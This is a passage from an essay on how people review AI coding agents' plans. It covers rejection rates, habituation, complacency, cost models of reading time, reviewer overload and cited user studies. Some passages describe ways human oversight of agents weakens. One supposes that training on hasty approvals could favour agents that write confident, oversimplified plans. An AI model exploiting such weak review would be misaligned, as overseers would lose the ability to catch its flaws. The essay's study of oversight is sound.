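A plan also gives a reviewer more to object to than a single command does. Suppose she finds fault with 3% of the steps in a plan, the same rate at which users reject commands, and sends the plan back if any step is wrong. If the faults are independent, she will reject 31% of plans with 12 steps and 39% of plans with 16. Reviewers who are equally strict about commands and plan steps could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures, so the higher rejection rate for plans need not reflect greater care. The calculation is only illustrative,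 because real faults tend to cluster.

Rejecting a plan often doesn't mean rejecting the project. If a developer answers "No, keep planning" to the first version and accepts the second, she has rejected half of the plans she saw, but the work still goes ahead. A rejection rate of 39% is consistent with users eventually approving a plan for every task, after seeing 1.6 versions on average. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks ended with an approved plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach, and the same distinction would make these statistics easier to interpret.

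In 2024 the software company Atlassian gave its engineers HULA, an agent that reads a task, plans which files to change and how, and writes code once an engineer approves the plan. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports that HULA produced plans for 527 tasks over two months and that engineers approved the plans for 433 of them, or 82%. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* says engineers could edit a plan or ask for a new one before approving it, so some of the approved plans may have been second or third attempts. The remaining 18% include tasks where the engineer stopped using HULA at the planning stage.

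Engineers using HULA also approved plans they had doubts about. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues surveyed 109 people who had used HULA to generate code, all of whom must have approved at least one plan. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done it themselves. Few disagreed outright, so many must have been neutral. Of the 433 approved plans, 56 (13%) led to code that engineers merged into the company's software. Problems with the code rather than the plans may explain much of that loss. But engineers who could throw the code away had little reason to study the plan, and some probably approved it just to see what HULA would write.

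Approving a half-read plan can still waste time. In an interview with Felder and colleagues, one practitioner reported skipping a section of a plan and said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

### Reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in reviews of finished code that people check less over time as they get used to an agent. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents between January and July 2025. The pull requests were in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

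The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so these rates aren't comparable with the 97% for permission prompts. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

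In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller, either. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the data best.

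The researchers also acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, which is a serious gap. All the main agents received updates in 2025. If their code got better, reviewers should have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The researchers treat the fall in comments as a sign of reduced effort, partly because it was concentrated among the reviewers whose approval rates rose. But better code would also produce that link, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong usually approves and has little to write.

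A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new colleague weakens the case that reviewers become less careful a little further. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 of these comments. As reviewers gained experience, they wrote fewer comments, but the comments stayed about as long, varied and specific as before, and were just as likely to ask a question or request a concrete change. The researchers had expected them to become vaguer. The reviewers could have read every pull request and found less to correct, or read some properly and approved the rest without checking.

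## Why does careful review fade?

A reviewer may stop reading plans because she is tired, because the last fifty were fine, or because she has decided that reading isn't worth her time. All three look the same in a log of approvals, but they need different remedies. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it won't change the mind of one who thinks reading isn't worth her time.

### Repeated prompts

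Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permission requests had been a real concern at first, but similar requests kept coming, and "after that, I stopped caring". A quarter of their survey respondents said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined.

Volume is a separate problem, because even a reviewer who still cares may not have time to read everything. In a screening questionnaire for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of how people give agents access to tools, only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. In the standard design used for comparison, that choice gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool from then on.

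The best measurement of the decline comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of habituation from that of tiredness.

The habit of approving trivial prompts without checking them may carry over to plans, where the decision matters more. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about pressing Enter over and over instead of discussing the plan. This is only one person's account, and plans should be less prone to habituation than trivial prompts because they appear less often and differ more from one another.

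### A run of good plans

Complacency is easier to justify than habituation, because an agent's good record is evidence that its next plan will be sound. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely after it has worked reliably several times.

A short run of good plans is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose that 2% of its plans are seriously flawed. The chance that fifty in a row are all sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A reviewer who catches half of the flawed plans has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong in fifty, and one who catches a tenth has a 90% chance. The agent therefore seems more reliable to a reviewer who checks less carefully, unless she later learns of the flaws she missed.

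Yu and colleagues tried to find out whether the growing leniency in their data came from changes in the reviewers or from better agents. For each reviewer, they fitted a statistical model that included both the number of earlier reviews and the calendar date. The number of reviews predicted approval better, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But a reviewer's count rises as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model can't separate the effects of count and date well. People who reviewed several agents also became more lenient towards Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, about nine or ten percentage points. That could mean the reviewers had changed or all three agents had improved.

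### Faults that rarely appear

Someone who keeps looking may still miss a fault because faults are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on the operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) cited laboratory studies of vigilance that found even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that alarms must do it. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A compulsory tick-box beside every step of a plan could fail in the same way.

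The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, so it doesn't transfer directly to someone who reads a new plan every hour or two. But when flawed plans are rare, a reviewer also gets little practice at catching them. If she reviews five plans a day and 2% are seriously flawed, she will see one flawed plan every ten working days. If she catches half of them, she will catch about one a month.

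Anthropic's testers may have caught so much less than Yan's participants partly because a smaller share of the plans they saw were flawed. A proper test would vary only that share.

### Leaving it to the next check

Some reviewers skim plans on purpose because they intend to check the work afterwards. In Felder and colleagues' interviews, five practitioners had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, and they often relied on undoing the work or inspecting the result later. Four of them were also among the six who hurried through plan review.

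But the later check may depend on the earlier one. Another of the ten barely reviewed finished code, because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found the same habit in interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the technology company where the researchers work. When reviewing finished work, several of these developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, sometimes including tests the agent had written. One explained that test results are easier to review than code.

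Each of these shortcuts can be reasonable, but together they can mean that nobody checks the plan carefully. At the online shop, the developer might skim the plan because a colleague will read the code. The colleague might skim the code because the developer approved the plan, and both might rely on tests that never open an old invoice.

Deadlines make this worse. A practitioner with three hours left to deliver something told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything". The practitioner planned to test the result and ship it if it worked.

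### When is a plan worth reading?

A simple model shows when such a decision makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a plan has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that the reviewer will catch the flaw if she reads the plan, *L* the hours lost if she doesn't catch it, and *c* the hours it takes to read. On average, reading saves *p* × *d* × *L* hours, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Reading a plan saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 hours if 2% of plans are flawed, the reviewer catches half of the flaws, and each missed flaw wastes 10 hours. She can therefore justify spending up to six minutes on each plan. If each missed flaw wastes 100 hours, she can justify up to an hour.

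| Share of plans with a serious flaw | Loss of 10 hours | Loss of 100 hours | Loss of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 0.2% | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 hour |

The model is crude because it treats reading as all or nothing, when a minute on the riskiest lines may catch more than ten minutes on the rest. But the model still explains why a bad outcome doesn't prove that someone should have read the plan. One practitioner lost 30 minutes by skipping a section of a plan. At the odds in the first row, avoiding that loss would justify only 18 seconds of reading.

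In the model, the time worth spending on a plan also depends on how many of its flaws a later check will catch. Suppose a missed flaw would waste 100 hours, but code review catches nine flaws in ten, and fixing each of those takes two hours. The average loss is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 hours, which justifies spending about seven minutes on the plan instead of an hour. If code review catches only half of the flaws, 31 minutes is justified. A developer who skims the plan is therefore relying on someone to read the code carefully.

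As agents improve, *p* falls and each plan justifies less reading time. This doesn't necessarily make the whole arrangement safer, because people may give a better agent bigger jobs or approve more of its plans. If *p* falls to a tenth while *L* grows tenfold, each plan justifies as much reading time as before. If people instead approve ten times as many plans, just as many flawed ones arrive, but each plan justifies only a tenth of the reading time. The remaining flaws may also be harder to spot, which would lower *d*, as habituation does. A reviewer who has become bad at finding flaws gains less from looking for them, so by this reasoning she should look even less.

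So far the reviewer has borne both the reading time and the losses from mistakes, but in practice other people often bear most of *L*. If a missed flaw wastes 100 hours in total but only ten of them are the reviewer's, six minutes of reading is worthwhile for her, while an hour would be worthwhile for everyone together. The coordinators in AtomicOrchid were in this position, since a hasty approval had no consequences for them but sent players off to find new partners. Felder and colleagues cite an observation by the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin that software for groups tends to fail when the people who do the extra work aren't the ones who benefit. Plan approval can easily have this problem. Telling reviewers to be careful won't fix it if their managers reward them only for finishing quickly.

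### Does supervising machines make people worse at it?

Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge the work. In Bainbridge's account, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control the plant get worse at it. They also forget how the plant behaves, because people retain that knowledge by using it and seeing whether their decisions worked.

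An operator who has to step in suddenly also has no time to build up context. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can examine them, so people move from doing the work to approving it. They then have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare alternatives and practise the task, and these abilities weaken. As that happens, they rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because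 it is fluent.

Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write confident, oversimplified plans, which would make good review even harder.

The evidence from people who use agents is strongest for the early steps, where surveys and interviews describe the move towards approval and the shortcuts that come with it. Developers also report becoming less familiar with the code. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" understanding code that an agent had written when they wanted to change something as small as a font size. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

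None of this shows that months of reviewing agents' work make someone a worse reviewer. The students may never have acquired the understanding they lacked, instead of losing it. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people lose skill comes mostly from research into older automation and other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews as evidence that the ability to oversee agents diminishes, but those interviews, all from July and August 2025, describe the shortcuts developers were taking at the time, not a decline in their ability. Researchers could test for a decline directly by planting flaws in plans and measuring how many the same reviewers catch before and after several months of working with an agent, with developers who kept writing their own code as a comparison group.

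The training step is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. They cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. This makes the loop plausible, but they give no example of an agent whose plans became easier to skim because of it.

Plan approval also differs from Bainbridge's control room in that the reviewer has more time. An operator may have seconds to rescue a failing process, but a plan stays on hold until someone answers. A reviewer who has lost track of the code can take an hour to read it again, if her employer allows it.

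### Remedies for a fading reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, which address different causes. Against fatigue, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts, and reviewing related actions together. Automated checks could handle anything that doesn't need human judgement. To preserve their skill, reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn what kinds of error to expect from AI.

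Other measures apply at the moment of approval. The reviewer might record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Organisations could plant known errors and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They could also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval and drop targets that reward output alone.

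Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't report a trial of all the remedies together. The remedies for bad incentives seem the most clearly necessary, since the others ask for effort that a reviewer under pressure has strong reasons to avoid. But at the shop, a reviewer with no stake in the release may also know the least about the invoices. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

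Recording one's own view first can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid had this effect, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A developer who must sketch her own plan before reading the agent's could also end up doing both jobs. The extra work might be worthwhile for a risky change such as a database migration, but not for a minor one such as a new button.

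### When skipping the review is sensible

The strongest objection is that much of the skipped review was never worth doing. If a developer can undo a bad change in two minutes, *L* is tiny, and reading the plan carefully wastes her time. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that the developers' shortcuts are "not lazy" but necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine.

Developers seem to adjust their effort to the stakes. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line for serious work on a larger system. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they oversee agents more closely when the work is important or risky. Felder and colleagues' interviewees often sent small changes straight to the agent without a plan, and did more planning for large features and sensitive parts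 of the system. It would therefore be a mistake to count every unread plan as a failure.

This reply is convincing when the work is reversible, but the reviewer has to know that it is before she decides how closely to read. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should state whether an action can be undone and how. Someone also has to notice the mistake while it is still easy to undo. The shop's developer could revert the new email-address form in minutes, but only once she knew about the missing invoices, and a customer might not look for an old invoice until the end of the tax year.

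## Do reviewers notice the flaws in a plausible plan?

A reviewer who reads a plan may still miss its flaws. Language models write orderly, fluent plans whether or not the plans will work. To test whether people can spot the flawed ones, researchers have to show many people the same plans and know in advance which those are.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people recruited online. Each person used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved.

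The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four groups of 60 to 64 people. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the others had to accept it as it was. Within both sets, some could steer the execution by approving each action, sending feedback or choosing a different action, and the others only saw the result. Nobody had a button for rejecting a plan outright, so the experiment tested judgement and editing more than approval.

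### As much trust in flawed plans as in sound ones

The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as sound. The original plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks were flawed, and the other three were sound. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

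The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in each of the four groups. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50, because half of the original plans were sound.

Participants were apparently as likely to distrust a sound plan as a flawed one. In the two groups that could not edit, people distrusted an average of 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at judging its plans.

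The scoring is open to criticism because participants had to predict whether the plan would produce a correct outcome, but the researchers marked them on the quality of the plan's text. The "flawed" credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so it was reasonable to trust it. The "sound" plan for the trip to Japan succeeded only 6% of the time, because the assistant made a bad choice while carrying it out. Participants who distrusted that plan lost a point, even though they had predicted the likely outcome.

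The currency task doesn't have this problem, because its plan could not succeed as written. The user wanted two trades, one to buy 10,000 euros and one to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both in a single main step, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so one trade never happened. Of the people who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

Read as ordinary English, that plan was complete. A reader could find the flaw only by remembering a rule from the tutorial about how the software worked. This makes missing the flaw more forgivable, but real plans have the same difficulty, because a developer may understand every line of a plan without knowing what the agent will do with it.

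The three flawed plans were also the only ones the researchers had classed as high-risk, based on ratings from a pilot study. So the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of higher risk. Both should have made people warier, but on average people distrusted these plans no more than the others.

### Edits that made plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

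| Task | Original plan | No control | Steering only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

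Editing made a statistically significant difference to the results of only two tasks. It helped with the currency task, where somebody had to split the faulty step for both trades to go through, and about one person in eight or ten succeeded. It harmed the alarm task, which had started with a sound plan. Editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, and all three sound plans got worse on average.

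Some of the damage may have come from the editing tools. Deleting a step also deleted everything beneath it, and participants used the delete button 394 times, more than twice as often as the add button. Some asked for an undo function. Study volunteers who see editing tools on the screen may also feel that they ought to use them, while a developer at work can more easily leave a good plan alone.

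Even so, the harm from editing sound plans matters for agents that usually plan well. Among people who could steer the execution, editing raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points on tasks with flawed plans and lowered it by 3 points on tasks with sound ones. If those averages held elsewhere, editing would raise the overall success rate only when more than about a quarter of plans were flawed. Among people who could not steer, editing lowered the average success rate on both kinds of task. These differences are too uncertain to give a reliable threshold, but it makes sense that editing would help less as sound plans become more common, because reviewers would have fewer flawed plans to fix and more sound ones to spoil.

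The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model now. A current agent would probably detect that a step contained two trades, and would choose a suitable itinerary far more often. The success rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The participants' difficulty in telling the plans apart may be more relevant today, since newer models write plans that are at least as fluent and whose remaining flaws are probably harder to spot.

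### Extra work for the reviewer

Steering was most useful in the trip task. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the plan could not have exposed this mistake, because the assistant had not made it yet. People who could steer saw the choice as it happened, and the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. But more than three quarters of these trips still went wrong, even though people could compare the itinerary with the request.

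On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire at the end, participants who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and steering the execution added effort. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". Another found planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

The group with both kinds of control also needed more time, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty. Their average success rate was 56%, not significantly different from the 54% for people with no control.

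People who edited plans were less confident about them, and people who steered were less confident about the execution. But their yes-or-no judgements were no better calibrated than anyone else's. They seem to have learned that the task was difficult without learning which plans were wrong.

### A puzzle that people could check

People notice flaws much better when they have all the information they need in front of them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The rules are simple. For instance, a robot in room 3 can't leave room 1, and every ball has to finish in the right room.

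Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, which searches through possible sequences of moves. Its plans were all correct. The other three planners used GPT-4o, a language model, and half of their plans were wrong. The basic version only presented its plans, a second added explanations, and a third let people ask for a revision.

Participants judged 76% of the basic language model's plans correctly and 88% of the classical planner's. Accepting every plan would have scored 100% with the classical planner and 50% with the language model, so the higher figure doesn't show better judgement. The share of incorrect plans that participants caught is a more useful measure. It would be about 64% for the language model if they wrongly rejected its correct plans as often as the classical planner's, or 12% of the time.

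That is far better than performance in the currency task. Participants could trace each move and compare the final position with the goal. After judging each of the basic planner's plans, they also learned whether it was right, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. A developer reviewing a software plan has few of these advantages. Whether the plan will work depends largely on files she may not have open, and she may not hear about a mistake for months.

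Explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 88%, a statistically significant improvement, but had no significant effect on trust. Participants read the explanations before making their decision, and each one said whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Chen and colleagues had prepared them knowing the right answer. An agent that could label its own bad plans this reliably would hardly need a reviewer to find them. More surprisingly, participants still got about one plan in eight wrong after reading the answer.

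For revision, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from there on. Accuracy was lower than with the basic planner (69% compared with 76%), while trust at the end was higher (4.45 compared with 3.85 on a seven-point scale). Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 30 participants both could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the revised plan had been corrected, although the same model wrote it.

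This possibility deserves a larger test, because asking for a revision is a normal part of plan approval. A reviewer who has found one fault may feel she has finished checking, but she needs to read the second draft too, particularly if the agent has changed parts she didn't complain about.

### Pilots and a computer's route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four situations in which they might need to change route because of bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, so inexperience can't explain the results.

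Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for a route that met them. The last ten had all of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began.

For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a route that the researchers knew was poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain, and its eastern route passed between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who only sketched. With such small groups, a gap as large as four to one would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

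Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a substantially different route, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not simply clicked "accept". Several drew a route to the west but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without asking how bad the weather around it might become. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

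Even a reviewer who thinks of an alternative herself can therefore find a fault in it and accept the proposal on the screen by default, although the proposal may have a worse fault. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this, because it doesn't explain what the pilots looked at or why.

Their explanation is clearest in an earlier case, in which every route the pilots chose was acceptable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took its path close to a storm, compared with only two of the ten who sketched their own. The sketchers had to choose each leg in turn. To choose the leg beside the storm, they had to zoom in, where they could see how little room they would have if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it was fine. Both groups had access to the same weather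 data, but only the sketchers had a reason to look closely at the data near the storm.

Sketching the routes themselves helped people see some risks, but some of them still planned poorly. In another case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, and their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketcher went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route. Another sketcher came up with the dangerous eastern route on his own.

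### Consent in the cockpit

Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001) tested approval more directly. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they had little time, and so let the automation go ahead.

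The conflicts were of two kinds, both described earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

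*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example that shows why extra actions are easy to miss. When a pilot selected a different landing runway, some flight computers also deleted the altitude limits for the descent. That made sense if the aircraft would now land from the opposite direction, but not if it was only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots tended to check whether the computer had done what they asked, and because it had, they had no reason to look for other changes.

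The same pattern appears in the currency task, where participants could see both trades in the plan but not how the software would carry them out. It also fits the online shop's invoices, where the developer can confirm that the plan changes a customer's email address, as she requested, without thinking about what else the change will affect.

Automating more of the work can also leave people without the knowledge they need to spot an impossible instruction. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

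More suspicion doesn't necessarily improve detection. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in automation was associated with poorer detection, as was high trust in air traffic control. The dissertation attributes the failures to detect problems partly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. A pilot who can't predict the system has nothing specific to check, even if they distrust it.

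These pilots had to review instructions while flying a descent, and time pressure made them worse at reviewing them. Someone approving an agent's plan usually has more time, but having more time isn't enough to know what the agent will do.

### Missing steps and silent defects

Recent studies of language models suggest that flaws are hardest to notice when nothing in the text looks odd. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to errors in a model's written reasoning and counted how often they missed an error and still reported high trust or agreement. When the reasoning left something out, this happened in 42% of cases if the model's final verdict was right and 35% if it was wrong. For contradictions and invented content, the figures were between 9% and 14%.

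Plans differ from chains of reasoning, but a missing step in a plan should be at least as hard to notice as a contradiction in a chain of reasoning. The contradiction is in the text, whereas reviewers can notice a missing step only if they already know what the plan should include. The shop's plan, for example, doesn't mention invoices.

Reviewers notice flaws much more readily when the flaws cause visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes returned faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the automated checks fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some missed it because they ran only generic checks, some because they never produced any evidence that could expose it, and some because they misread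 such evidence.

The study concerns finished code, and flaws in plans are probably harder to notice. When a reviewer reads a plan, nothing has run yet, so no test can fail. Unless the software checks the plan itself, nothing alerts the reviewer to its flaws. A fluent plan also seldom contains anything startling enough to make a reviewer more careful. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed before the study said they became careful again only after noticing that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it".

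Presenting an agent's work more clearly doesn't necessarily help reviewers notice its flaws. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with important effects when they read an ordinary, wordy record. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Saving time is useful, though more confidence is a drawback if accuracy hasn't improved.

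### What a request for approval adds

A request for approval pauses the work, which helps when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. In AtomicOrchid, for example, a coordinator saw that two players were already walking to a target. The pause also gives reviewers a chance to fix flaws that are hard to repair later. In the currency experiment, only people who could edit the plan ever completed both trades, because steering the execution could not restore a missing step.

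An approval request doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for. With the robot puzzle, people had explicit rules and probably caught more than half of the bad plans. With the currency plan, the text didn't include the crucial rule, and at most a fifth of the people who couldn't edit the plan expressed distrust. Anthropic's testers stopped a similarly small share of planted commands, although approving a single command is a different task from approving a plan. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the available information caused the gap, but it is a more convincing explanation than carelessness. Layton's pilots, for example, were experienced and most of them examined alternatives, but some still chose the dangerous route.

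Asking reviewers a specific question about a plan may help more than simply asking them to review it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users think about something before they can continue. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

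The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental workload, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. People's opinion of a review tool is therefore a poor guide to whether it improves their judgement. Combining the two kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants could also inspect a finished draft alongside the plan. Reviewers normally don't have one when they approve a plan, so the results may not fully apply to an agent that hasn't started work.

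The result does fit what happened to the pilots: a question about assumptions directs a reader to a particular weak point, much as choosing the next leg made a pilot zoom in on the storm. Before opening the agent's plan, the shop's developer could spend a minute listing everything that uses a customer's email address, which would take far less time than writing a rival plan. If invoices are on her list but not in the plan, she has a good chance of noticing. But she won't learn that the shop files invoices by email address from making the list or from being asked to approve the plan, if she doesn't already know it.

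## When does planning detail overload the reviewer?

The shop's developer can easily spare a minute to list everything that uses a customer's email address if she reviews one plan in a morning, but that minute may be most of the time she has for a plan if she supervises several agents. Long plans take time to read, and frequent plans leave less time for each. After every interruption, she also has to remember what an agent was doing before she can judge what it proposes. Length, frequency or interruptions alone can overload her.

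### Eight agents and one reviewer

A reviewer who supervises eight agents, each producing three plans an hour, receives 24 plans an hour. If she does nothing else, she has 2.5 minutes for each. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she could read a 600-word plan in that time, but she would have no time left to open any files and check it.

In practice she has less than 2.5 minutes, because each plan belongs to a different job. She has to recall what she asked that agent to do, what she told it last time and which part of the system it is changing. The work fits into an hour only if

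*n* × *k* × (*r* + *t*) ≤ 60,

where *n* is the number of agents, *k* is the number of plans each produces per hour, *r* is the minutes she needs to recover the context, and *t* is the minutes she spends examining the plan. With three plans an hour from each agent, the longest she can spend examining a plan is:

| Agents | Plans per hour | No time to recover context | 1 minute to recover | 2 minutes to recover |
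|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 24 | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 30 seconds |

Two minutes of remembering per plan takes up a fifth of the reviewer's hour with two agents and four fifths with eight. With eight agents, shorter plans would help her very little. The recovery times are only examples, since nobody seems to have a reliable figure for this kind of work. In 2022 the National Academies still listed sudden peaks in workload, untimely interruptions and the effort of tracking several AI systems among the problems that needed research.

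She could still spend five minutes on each plan, but she would then answer only 12 an hour, and the agents would have to wait. If an agent needs 20 minutes between an approval and its next plan, it would spend about 15 minutes of every 40 waiting in her queue. Her manager can see idle agents on a dashboard but can't see whether she has read a plan, so she will probably feel more pressure to shorten the queue than to read properly.

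### Reasons, predictions and doubts

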